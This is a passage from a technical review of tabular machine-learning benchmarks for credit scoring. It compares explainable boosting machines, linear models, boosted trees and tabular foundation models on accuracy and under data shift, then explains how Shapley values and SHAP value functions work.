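Elo ratings ignore the margin of each win, so a model that loses every match narrowly gets the same rating as one that loses every match badly. In the scores that Erickson and colleagues publish for each dataset, the margins for yes/no outcomes are mostly tiny. LightGBM's AUC is at most 0.002 higher than the EBM's on more than half of the 30 datasets with such outcomes. Its lead is below 0.01 on at least 26 of them, and the EBM is ahead on at least six. Logistic regression does worse and trails LightGBM by a median of about 0.018.

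Four of the datasets are about consumer credit (AUC, tuned and ensembled where possible):

| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity loans | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |

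Given 1,000 random pairs from the first dataset, each with one borrower who got into trouble and one who did not, the EBM would rank 865 correctly, LightGBM 867 and logistic regression 841. The larger gap on the German data means little, because that dataset has so few records that scores vary by about 0.02 from one split to the next.

Comparing the EBM with LightGBM alone slightly understates how much accuracy the EBM gives up, because another black box may do better on a given dataset. The EBM's median deficit is about 0.009 against whichever model turned out best on each of the 30 datasets. That figure slightly overstates the loss, since an analyst has to choose a model before seeing the test results.

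On some datasets, however, the EBM falls behind boosted trees. On data about which drivers accept a shopping coupon, the EBM scores 0.807 and LightGBM 0.845. On data about employees' requests for access to computer systems, the EBM scores 0.842, below even logistic regression at 0.851, while CatBoost reaches 0.883. Nearly every feature in the access data is categorical, and CatBoost specialises in such features, so the EBM's low score may come from how it handles categories rather than from a lack of flexibility.

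When the outcome is a number, the EBM gives up much more. On at least seven of the 13 such datasets, its typical error (the root of the average squared error) is about 8% or more above LightGBM's, and for house prices in Miami the excess is 23%. The range is wide:

| Outcome | Linear regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,499 |
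| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 17.27 | 10.21 | 9.26 | 9.08 |
| Noise from an airfoil | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

On the insurance data, the EBM is the best single model. On the airfoil data, it closes about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the linear model and the best model, and on the protein data, about 40%.

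Noise probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of task. In the loan example, leaving out a strong interaction barely raised the error against actual outcomes, because whether a given borrower defaults is largely chance. Physical measurements are much less noisy, so the error reflects the full effect of a missing interaction. Classification datasets with little noise show a similar pattern. For airline passengers' satisfaction, the EBM's AUC is 0.986 and LightGBM's is 0.995. The difference is only 0.009, but LightGBM ranks about 5 pairs in 1,000 wrongly and the EBM 14. Improvability is a relative measure, so this gap counts as huge, and a handful of such cases contribute heavily to the EBM's average of 14.4%. Depending on the measure, the same benchmark can therefore show that the EBM loses four times out of five, that the best model would cut its errors by a seventh,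 or that the EBM trails by 0.002.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

TabArena accepts new models, and tabular foundation models have since taken the top places. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives the ratings of 37 selected methods as of October. The top eight are all foundation models, led by TabFM at 1,883 and EXAONE-Tabular at 1,850, with TabPFN-3 at 1,729. The best ordinary neural network, RealMLP, is at 1,558 and LightGBM is at 1,483, both tuned and ensembled. TabFM leads LightGBM by about 400 points without any tuning. If the EBM is still about 240 points behind LightGBM, as it was in 2025, TabFM would beat the EBM on roughly 97% of datasets.

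Ratings from different tables are not comparable, because they depend on which opponents are included. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of October, includes a larger comparison of 99 entries, in which TabPFN-3 has 1,626 points, 103 fewer than in the smaller table. The paper's own model, also called TabAbax, has 1,676 points and ranks only 11th.

The newest models are also closer together on classification than on regression. *TabFM* (2026), the report that introduced the leading model in the smaller table, puts the top four classification methods within 130 points of each other, so the first should beat the fourth only about two times in three. On regression, TabFM leads TabPFN-3 by 189 points. A top rank can mean little for lending, since even the older TabPFNv2, which beats the EBM on the home equity data, does so by only 0.002.

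The accuracy gap between interpretable models and the best black boxes has widened since 2025 because the black boxes have improved. The increase probably matters least where outcomes are noisy, since no model can predict random variation.

### Studies that focus on interpretable models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned the models' settings over 68,500 runs and also inspected the plots that the GAMs produce. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

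That conclusion is compatible with TabArena's ranking. A strict trade-off would require the interpretable model to lose on every dataset, so a few datasets where a GAM wins or ties are enough to refute it, and TabArena also has some. But a GAM can still lose on average, and someone choosing a model needs to know by how much and on what kind of data.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of interpretable models with each other, with more than 700,000 training runs on 137 regression datasets and 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. Its count of 16 methods consists of nine for regression and seven for classification, with four methods, including the EBM, counted in both. The study shows how much results depend on which interpretable model an analyst picks, but it includes no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy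 interpretable models give up.

For regression, the methods fell into three tiers:

1. EBMs had the best average rank.
2. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula; IGANN, a small neural network constrained to be a GAM; and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes unneeded terms.
3. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction (which copies the outcomes of the most similar records) came last.

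The difference in raw scores between EBMs and symbolic regression, which produces an explicit formula, was not statistically significant. However, symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, even with more time to search. Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing the final formula favours short ones too strongly.

In classification, EBMs were slightly ahead, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class) was clearly behind, and the other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the methods' average performance on a dataset from characteristics such as its size and how closely a linear model fits it. Their predictions accounted for 64% of the variation in regression and 28% in classification. For regression, they could usually predict which of two methods would do better and by how much, but they almost never could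 for classification. An analyst with a yes/no outcome therefore has little choice but to try several models. The small differences between most classification methods agree with the small margins for yes/no outcomes in TabArena, though the two studies use different measures of accuracy and mostly different models.

Rudin objected that Breiman had judged trees by an algorithm that never looked for the best tree. Billa and colleagues compared GOSDT, which does search for the best small tree, with ordinary trees at most six questions deep. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, which made them easier to read, but their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. The search therefore did not narrow the accuracy gap with better models.

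Billa and colleagues also found that the EBM outperformed IGANN. IGANN's developers had reported that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the EBM no interactions.

Readable models can also take longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary decision tree, because proving that no better small tree exists requires a huge search. IGANN, which fits smooth curves with neural networks, was the slowest method in their timing comparison, though they ran it without a graphics processor, which would have helped. EBMs, IGANN and polynomial regression took ten to a hundred times as long as the simplest methods. These differences hardly matter to a lender that refits a model once a quarter, since they capped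 the final training of each model at five minutes.

### A lending model with ten features

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested whether a readable model can also be small. They used loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, of which about 20% had defaulted. Loans issued up to July 2015 served for training and later ones for testing. With all 87 features, the results were:

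| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 |
| XGBoost | 0.669 |
| EBM | 0.674 |

Schwartz and colleagues then ranked the features by their SHAP values in the XGBoost model and refitted simpler models on the top few. Using more than ten features brought no substantial improvement. The EBM with few features did at least as well as XGBoost. Penalized logistic tree regression, which feeds yes/no splits from very small trees into a logistic regression, did worse than both.

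The EBM's win is weak evidence that it is the better model, because Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the full models extensively, and TabArena shows that boosted trees gain far more from tuning than EBMs do. The more informative result is that all three models are within 0.01 of each other. The features in this dataset predict default so weakly that a more flexible model has almost no advantage. Semenova and colleagues expect simple models to do well on noisy data like this.

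Adding up to nine pairwise interaction terms to the small EBM improved the F1 score, which combines the share of defaults caught with the share of predicted defaults that are correct, by only 0.4% at most. In one interaction, people with high incomes and small loans appeared more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, although the separate effects of income and loan size both ran in the expected direction. A loan officer would have trouble defending this interaction, and leaving it out would barely lower the F1 score.

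### When an additive model stops being readable

The EBM's good results support the case for interpretable models only if people can read the EBMs. They clearly can read the one for the Lending Club data, which has ten curves and no pairwise terms. But one TabArena dataset, on the biological effects of molecules, has 1,777 columns. An EBM for it may have well over a thousand curves, and nobody will look at them all. The model is still additive, and a person can redo any single prediction by hand, but this makes it much less transparent than a model that fits on a page of plots.

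Every EBM in TabArena, even with default settings, averages the predictions of several fitted models. When the outcome is a number, an analyst can merge these models into one, because the average of several EBMs is also a sum of curves and pair terms. The merged model may have more pair terms than any of the originals, since each can select different pairs. When the outcome is yes or no, the average of the predicted probabilities is not exactly additive, so an analyst who wants a single readable formula has to average the curves instead and accept slightly different predictions. The EBM's 1,292 points are therefore an optimistic figure for a model that a bank could print and file.

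The loss of accuracy is larger under a stricter standard of readability. TabArena includes no short rule lists or small single trees, so it doesn't measure how a three-rule model would do. Billa and colleagues tested small trees, which were in the bottom tier for regression. Linear models are the easiest to read in TabArena, and the best model's error is on average 31% lower than theirs, compared with 14% lower than the EBM's.

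### Rudin's claim and Breiman's

Rudin's claim that methods usually differ little on data with meaningful features holds up well when a full-size EBM predicts a yes/no outcome about people. In the consumer credit datasets with more than 10,000 records, the EBM is within 0.004 of the best single model. The claim holds up much less well for numerical outcomes, even though the features are just as meaningful. On Miami house prices, the EBM's error is 23% higher than LightGBM's, although features such as a house's age and distance from the sea are easy to understand. Meaningful features are therefore not sufficient, and the amount of noise in the outcome seems to matter at least as much, which is consistent with Rudin's later argument about noise.

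On average, accuracy rises from linear models through EBMs and boosted trees to foundation models. This supports Breiman's view that simple models are less accurate, but that view is a poor guide to individual cases. The EBM beats the random forest more often than not, logistic regression beats LightGBM on data about blood donors and fitness-club members, and nearest-neighbour prediction, one of the easiest methods to explain, has the lowest rating in TabArena.

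The results here do not test either claim on text or images, because TabArena excludes tables derived from them. Rudin did not extend the claim about similar performance to raw pixels or words, which have little meaning individually.

Benchmarks also cannot test Rudin's other argument, that a readable model helps the analyst find mistakes in the data and build better features. Every model in a benchmark is trained and tested on the same fixed table, whereas the larger gains in Rudin's electrical-grid project came from reprocessing the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that feature engineering could improve the results further and change the ranking. To measure how much a readable model helps, researchers would have to give teams of analysts the same raw data but different kinds of model, and compare their results.

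## Benchmarks: which models hold up when data change

TabArena draws its training and test records at random from the same table, so both come from the same population. A lender's model has to score people who apply next year, perhaps in a region where the lender has never worked. In theory, either a linear or a flexible model can perform better after such a change, depending on how much of the nonlinear pattern still holds. Several benchmarks now provide evidence on the common assumption that simple models are safer.

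### The drop and the remaining score

A model's drop is its score on familiar data minus its score on changed data. Its remaining score is its score on changed data. The model with the smallest drop may not have the highest remaining score.

In the loan example, suppose that the interaction between late payments and high debt weakens somewhat, and that the lender keeps using a model from before the change:

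| Applicant | New true risk | Old exact table | Old additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Late payment only | 32.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| High debt only | 22.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Both | 67.5 | 70 | 62.5 |

Leaving noise aside, the change raises the exact table's squared error from 0 to 6.25 and lowers the additive formula's from 56.25 to 25. The flexible table's error is still a quarter of the simple formula's, so a lender who chose the model with the smaller drop in accuracy would choose the less accurate one.

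In the extreme case, a model that gives every applicant the same score has an AUC of 0.5 before and after any change, so its AUC never drops. The drop in AUC is still useful for deciding how far to discount the accuracy figure in a validation report, but it doesn't show that the model is at fault. If a recession makes default depend more on luck, every model's AUC falls, even that of a model refitted to the new data.

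### How researchers build a change into a test

There are four common designs, and each can show something different:

- Researchers can train on older records and test on later ones. This is closest to how a lender uses a model, but the result depends on what happened in those years. Data from a calm decade cannot show how a model copes with a crisis.
- They can hold out whole groups, such as regions, hospitals or customers. This shows whether a pattern carries over to places or people the model has never seen, provided that future groups differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other.
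- They can withhold a range of outcomes, for example by training on cheap houses and testing on expensive ones. This tests extrapolation, which is hard for trees because each leaf predicts an average of outcomes it has seen. In the test of this kind by Billa and colleagues, EBMs stayed first, while LASSO, a linear model with a penalty on its weights, gained on polynomial models and trees.
- They can delete features from the test records, as if a data supplier had failed. They control exactly how much is lost, but the result depends on how they fill the gaps.

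The right test design also depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who work with the same bank transactions. One looks for past fraud, so a random split is fair, because the cases to check come from the same period as the known ones. The other wants to block fraud as it happens and has to test on later transactions, since a random split would reward the model for patterns that only hold within a period.

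### Do accuracy before and after a shift go together?

In 2023, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt built TableShift, a set of classification tasks with a shift between training and test data. They found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the shifted data too. The same year, Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong built another collection of datasets, WhyShift, and found that concept shift is common in real tables. Much earlier research had concentrated on covariate shift, where a good flexible model needs no correction.

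Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, provide a newer check. They took nine datasets with only numerical features from the two collections, cut the largest to 50,000 records, and tested seven models on each, both with the shift and without it. Averaged over four measures of performance, the models ranked as follows (1 is best):

| Model | Average rank without shift | Average rank with shift |
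|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| ModernNCA | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Basic neural network | 6.75 | 6.00 |

ModernNCA is a neural network that predicts from the most similar training records. Apart from ties, the models are in the same order in both columns, which agrees with the TableShift finding. But the comparison covers only seven models on data from the same collections, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

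D'Amour and colleagues found only a weak link of this kind between two populations, but their models were all about equally good to begin with. Held-out accuracy can distinguish a good model from a mediocre one but may not help choose among several good ones, which is the choice a careful lender usually faces.

Cheng and colleagues also compared XGBoost and TabPFN v2 by type of shift. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. They conclude that TabPFN v2 is better suited to covariate shift than to concept shift. That is plausible, but the two types of shift occur in different datasets, so other differences between those datasets could also explain the result.

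### BeyondArena

*Beyond IID* introduces the largest recent comparison, BeyondArena, as an extension of the TabArena benchmark. ("IID" stands for independent and identically distributed, the usual term for data where a random split is appropriate.) Its curators collected 1,128 datasets and kept 142, each with between about 150 and 1.3 million records. The test records are chosen at random in 103 datasets, come from later dates in 21, and come from unseen groups in 18. The 11 models are a linear baseline (linear or logistic regression), two kinds of forest, three kinds of boosted trees, two neural networks trained on each table, and three tabular foundation models.

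Over all 142 datasets, the neural network RealMLP has the highest Elo rating, 1,283, on a scale that gives XGBoost with default settings 1,000. The foundation model TabPFN-2.6 follows at 1,224, then the neural network TabM at 1,212, CatBoost at 1,208, the foundation model TabICLv2 at 1,205 and LightGBM at 1,188. Random forests are at 962 and the linear baseline is last at 889. (All the trained models are tuned and ensembled here, with 25 random settings each, far fewer than the 200 in TabArena.)

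Foundation models significantly outperform all other models on half of the benchmark's datasets, and on another 20% at least one of them matches the best of the rest. They do worst on large tables and on unseen groups. TabPFN-2.6 and one other foundation model could not run on tables with more than 100,000 training records, so the benchmark uses the results of a default random forest for them there. This doesn't explain the weakness on large tables, because TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 did run on them and also fell far behind.

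Foundation models also look weak on later dates, but dataset size may be the reason, since more than half of those datasets are large. A regression in *Beyond IID* separates the two effects by predicting the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries from the dataset's properties. The predicted rank is 8.0 places worse with more than 100,000 training records and 5.9 places worse with unseen groups. Once size is accounted for, later dates worsen it by only 0.2 places, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a change of group hurt foundation models more than their competitors, but the passage of time did not.

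The results on grouped data need some caution. RealMLP has the best average rank on the 18 grouped datasets, but only 5% of the pairwise comparisons between entries there are statistically significant, compared with 75% for random splits. Developers of TabPFN, TabICLv2 and RealMLP also worked on the benchmark. RealMLP's first place is a little less believable as a result, but the finding that foundation models struggle with new groups is more believable because some of the people reporting it build such models.

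### How the linear baseline does on each kind of split

Based on the overall ratings, LightGBM should beat the linear baseline on about 85% of BeyondArena's datasets, compared with 97% of TabArena's. The difference should not be attributed to shift, because BeyondArena tunes the flexible models less and has 52 datasets with at most 1,000 training records, where simple models should do relatively well even without shift.

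The scores for single datasets are more informative. The last column of this table covers 38 of the 142 datasets and counts how often the linear baseline beats all three kinds of boosted trees, with every model tuned and ensembled:

| Test records | Datasets | Best average rank | Linear beats all boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 103 | TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 2 of 17 |
| Later dates | 21 | RealMLP (neural network) | 0 of 11 |
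| Unseen groups | 18 | RealMLP (neural network) | 4 of 10 |

There is no sign that the linear baseline is safer on later dates. Its typical error is sometimes only slightly higher than that of the boosted trees, as in predicting cooking times (0.483 versus 0.476 to 0.477), and sometimes much higher, as in predicting delivery times (0.874 versus about 0.515).

Unseen groups are the only setting where the linear baseline often wins. The clearest case is detecting pancreatic cancer in mice, where it has an AUC of 0.62 and the boosted trees have AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. That dataset has 181 records and 6,771 features, so estimation error alone could explain why the flexible models fail. Two of the other three wins are also on small biomedical tables, with 370 and 1,080 records. The fourth is on a dataset of electric motor temperatures, where the boosted trees lose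 despite its 1.3 million records. The linear baseline has a typical error of 2.21 there, compared with 2.36 for the best boosted trees.

Even so, the linear baseline is the best model on only one of these four datasets, pancreatic cancer. A neural network beats it on the other three, and on the motor data RealMLP cuts the error to 1.77. These cases are therefore better evidence against boosted trees than for simple models.

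Two of the datasets concern consumer credit (AUC, with all models except TabICLv2 tuned and ensembled):

| Dataset | Split | Logistic regression | LightGBM | XGBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | Later dates | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.836 |
| American Express | Unseen customers | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.937 |

Boosted trees keep a modest lead over logistic regression in both tables, about the same size as their leads in TabArena or smaller. The foundation model comes last in both, probably because each table has more than a million records. Foundation models top TabArena's leaderboard, so a bank that used it to pick a model could end up with one that does worse than logistic regression on its own loans.

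BeyondArena mostly measures how well models score under a shift. It doesn't give each dataset a matching score without the shift, so it cannot show whether flexible models drop further than linear ones. The exceptions are two datasets on which the team ran six of the models both with and without the shift. On musk, where many rows describe the same molecule, nearly every model has an error of almost zero with a random split, because rows about the same molecule appear in both the training and the test data. The task becomes much harder when the test molecules are new. The order of the models also changes, with about 80% of pairs keeping their order on musk and about 75% on the other dataset, which concerns the running times of algorithms. So good models are less likely to stay good when the original test was flawed.

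The choice of split also matters during tuning. When the team tuned models for later dates or unseen groups, checking each setting on later records or separate groups gave better results than checking it on random records. The linear baseline and LightGBM both gained significantly, so the problem affects linear models too. A lender can do this at no cost by checking settings on last year's loans.

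### When features go missing

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model loses some of its inputs after training. The researchers removed features from the test records of 12 datasets and filled each gap with the feature's average in the training data, or with the most common value for categorical features. In the main experiment, they removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the features at random and averaged the results over up to 10,000 combinations. They tested 24 models, including three kinds of boosted trees, many neural networks and three language models, but no linear models.

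Losing features hurt the models roughly in proportion to the features' importance, as measured by their correlations. Cheng and colleagues also report that models that do well on complete data tend to do well when features are missing. Gaining features did no harm, because the models do not use inputs they were not trained on.

With 80% of the features removed, XGBoost's accuracy on yes/no outcomes fell by 0.328. The accuracy of TabLLM and UniPredict, two language models adapted to tables, fell by only 0.066 and 0.074, the smallest drops of all. These small drops could mean either that the two models cope well with missing data or that they made little use of the features in the first place.

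The later test of TabPFN v2 uses the same 12 datasets and gives both the drops and the scores. These are the results with complete data and with 60% of the features missing:

| Model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, 60% missing | Error, complete | Error, 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.869 | 0.714 | 0.902 | 1.818 |
| ModernNCA | 0.869 | 0.568 | 0.940 | 1.499 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.852 | 0.635 | 0.928 | 1.184 |
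| XGBoost | 0.842 | 0.581 | 0.922 | 1.762 |
| Random forest | 0.838 | 0.583 | 0.925 | 1.738 |
| RealMLP | 0.813 | 0.672 | 0.926 | 1.802 |
| Basic neural network | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.997 | 1.125 |

(Accuracy is for yes/no outcomes, where higher is better. Error is the typical error for numerical outcomes, where lower is better.)

On yes/no outcomes, CatBoost drops by 0.155 and the basic neural network by only 0.107, but CatBoost remains the more accurate of the two. On numerical outcomes, CatBoost goes from the smallest error to the largest, while the basic network goes from last place to first. Accuracy on complete data does not predict the final ranking of these seven models well. CatBoost and ModernNCA start level on yes/no outcomes, but CatBoost finishes first and ModernNCA last.

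The way the gaps are filled may be part of the explanation. In the loan example, suppose the lender loses the debt records and enters the average, 0.5, for everybody. The formula 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD then predicts 15% or 50%, depending on late payments, which are the best possible predictions without the debt records. A tree that splits on whether D is above 0.5 matches the formula when the real debt records are available, but with the average filled in, everybody falls in its low-debt group and it predicts 10% or 30%. Its squared error is 425, compared with 212.5 for the formula. Averages can cause errors like this in trees, but they can't be the full explanation, because RealMLP is a neural network and its error on numerical outcomes rises about as much as that of the trees.

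Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to lost features, but their figures only partly support this. On yes/no outcomes, it loses more accuracy than CatBoost and the basic network but less than XGBoost, random forests and ModernNCA. On numerical outcomes, only the basic network holds up better.

When all features are missing, every record looks the same, so each model gives every record the same prediction. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right at least half the time. Random forests, RealMLP, XGBoost and TabPFN v2 have average accuracies between 0.446 and 0.483, so they must have predicted the rarer outcome on some datasets. A lender whose data feed fails completely would do better to switch off the model and use the overall default rate.

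The same paper also tests whether models can detect records from a class that was absent from their training data, and none can do so reliably. Cheng and colleagues left one class out of the training data and flagged test records as new when the model's confidence was low. TabPFN v2 had the best average rank, but its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on three of the four datasets and 0.67 on the other.

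Across all their tests, Cheng and colleagues find that tree-based models remain the best general choice, but the margin is small. CatBoost has an average rank of 3.37, and TabPFN v2 has 3.53. The average also includes a first place for random forests on missing features, which is hard to reconcile with the scores in the table above.

### Are simple models safer?

The results give little support to the idea that simple models are generally safer. Linear models usually predict worse than boosted trees on later data, as they do on familiar data. They do comparatively better on unseen groups, particularly when there are few records, but some flexible model usually still beats them. Whether linear models lose less performance when data change is still largely unknown, because TabFSBench and the TabPFN v2 tests include no linear model and BeyondArena rarely measures the loss.

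The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these benchmarks includes an EBM or any other GAM with curves, which are readable but not linear. Billa and colleagues' result is encouraging for EBMs, but it covers one artificial kind of shift and compares EBMs only with other interpretable models. On consumer credit data with random splits, EBMs come close to boosted trees in accuracy. If accuracy before and after a shift tends to move together, they should also come close on later loans, but somebody needs to test this directly.

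Another possible advantage of a readable model is that a person might spot a bad rule and remove it before the model goes into use. A benchmark cannot measure this, because nobody looks at the models before the test. For example, models can overfit to a column that identifies the group, so BeyondArena's software deletes that column when the task is to predict single records from new groups. A lender who left the branch number in the data would have the same problem. In a linear formula or an EBM, a loan officer could see a large effect for branch 12 and would know that it is useless for a branch that opens next year. In a sum of 500 trees, the same effect is spread over many questions and is easy to miss.

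Reading the model can also show in advance how large an error a failure would cause. In the additive formula 2.5 + 35L + 25D, a wrong debt record changes the estimate by at most 25 points.

This kind of inspection can catch rules that look wrong. It is much less useful for catching a rule that is sensible today but will stop holding in a recession, because nothing in the formula distinguishes that rule from one that will last. If concept shift is as common as the WhyShift results suggest, a lender with a readable model still has to compare its predictions with new outcomes as they come in.

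## What Shapley values compute, and why exact computation is expensive

A lender whose boosted trees clearly beat its EBM may keep the trees and explain their predictions with SHAP. For each applicant, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. The meaning of these numbers depends on the division rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, and on the value function, which defines the model's prediction when only some features are known.

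### The formula

The loan applicant with both a late payment and high debt has a risk of 70%. If the two problems are again independent and each affects half of all applicants, somebody who knows neither fact can only predict the average, 32.5%. Knowing only about the late payment gives a prediction of 50%, the average of 30% and 70%. Knowing only about the debt gives 45%, and knowing both gives 70%.

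How much each fact adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Late payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 50 − 32.5 = 17.5 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| High debt first | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 32.5 = 12.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21.25 | 16.25 |

In general, let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the coalition S are known, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all d! orders:

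φᵢ = (1/d!) × sum over all orders of [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ]

where B is the set of features that come before i in the order. Many orders put the same features before i, so it saves work to group them. This gives the second form of the formula, a sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight of a coalition S is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, the empty coalition and the coalition containing the other feature each have weight 1/2. With three features, the empty coalition and the pair of other features each have weight 1/3, and the two single-feature coalitions each have weight 1/6.

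The values measure departures from the average, so they differ from one applicant to the next. For a late payer with low debt, whose risk is 30%, the late payment has a value of 13.75 points and the low debt has a value of −16.25. The values also don't show how the risk would change if a fact changed. The first applicant's high debt has a value of 16.25, but paying it off would lower the risk by 40 points.

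### What the axioms establish

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide the total that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gap. Here 21.25 + 16.25 = 70 − 32.5.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the consequence for ensembles, which is that an analyst can explain each component model separately and combine the results.

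The loan example shows why only one division is possible. The gap of 37.5 points has three parts: 17.5 that late payment adds alone, 12.5 that debt adds alone, and 7.5 that appear only when both are known. Each part can be treated as a separate game. In the first, debt is a dummy, so by efficiency late payment gets all 17.5 points. In the second, debt likewise gets all 12.5. In the third, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each 3.75. By linearity, the totals are 21.25 for late payment and 16.25 for debt. A game with any number of features splits into parts like these, so the axioms always determine a single division.

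All four axioms are needed. A lender who always revealed late payment first would get values of 17.5 and 20, which satisfy every axiom except symmetry. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a slightly different set of axioms and claimed that symmetry followed from the others. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) disproved this by applying a fixed order to a model that multiplies three features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives another counterexample and proves that the values are unique once symmetry is added back.

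The larger limitation is that the theorem takes v as given, but a machine learning model does not define v. The model predicts from complete records, so someone has to choose what it predicts from incomplete ones. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that make this choice differently and produce very different values, each of which is the unique Shapley value for its own v. They conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as an argument for any one method.

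An axiom that holds for v may also fail for the model. Suppose the model is 10 + 20L + 20D, which treats the two features identically, and 10% of applicants have a late payment while 50% have high debt. For an applicant with both, late payment gets 18 points and debt gets 10. Sundararajan and Najmi count cases like this as failures of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result is sensible because the rarer feature explains more of the applicant's difference from the average. Their reply seems right, but a reader who expects equal weights to produce equal values will still misread the numbers.

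### Three ways to leave a feature out

The simplest value function compares the applicant with one reference record, which supplies the values of unknown features. If the reference applicant has neither a late payment nor high debt, late payment gets 35 points and high debt gets 25. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this version, which they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of axioms about the model itself, including the requirement that changing a feature's units must not change its Shapley value. The analyst still has to choose the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that for a rejected loan applicant, the reference could match the applicant on everything that cannot be changed. If the reference applicant also has a late payment but has low debt, debt gets all 40 points of the difference.

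The other two versions average over many records:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over background records z

conditional: v(S) = average of f(z) over records z that agree with x on S

Here f is the model and x the applicant. The marginal version keeps the applicant's known values and fills in the rest from each background record in turn, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditional version uses only background records that share the known values. The two versions are equal if the features are independent. Otherwise they generally differ, and researchers have not settled on a default. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls the marginal version standard, while *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) calls the conditional version standard.

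Suppose again that late payments and high debt always occur together, and that half of applicants have both. The average prediction is 40%. Under the marginal version, knowing only about the late payments gives 50%, because half of the background records have low debt, and knowing only about the high debt gives 45%. Late payments get 17.5 points and debt gets 12.5. Under the conditional version, either fact implies the other, so each alone gives 70%, and the two features get 15 points each.

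### The dispute over dependent features

Under the two versions, the four models that fit such data perfectly get these values for late payment and debt:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Tree using L alone | 30 and 0 | 15 and 15 |
| Tree using D alone | 0 and 30 | 15 and 15 |
| Linear rule, 10 + 30L + 30D | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |
| True formula | 17.5 and 12.5 | 15 and 15 |

Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional column because it gives debt half the credit in the first tree, which never uses debt. They argue that explaining an algorithm means saying how its inputs cause its output, and that the way to find out is to set one input by hand and leave the others alone. Setting the late-payment field to 1 does not change anyone's debt, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution. This is the marginal version, which is why many people call it interventional.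 The argument does not depend on whether late payments cause debt in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi share the objection and give a practical reason for it. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could see a large value for that characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero values to the other seven.

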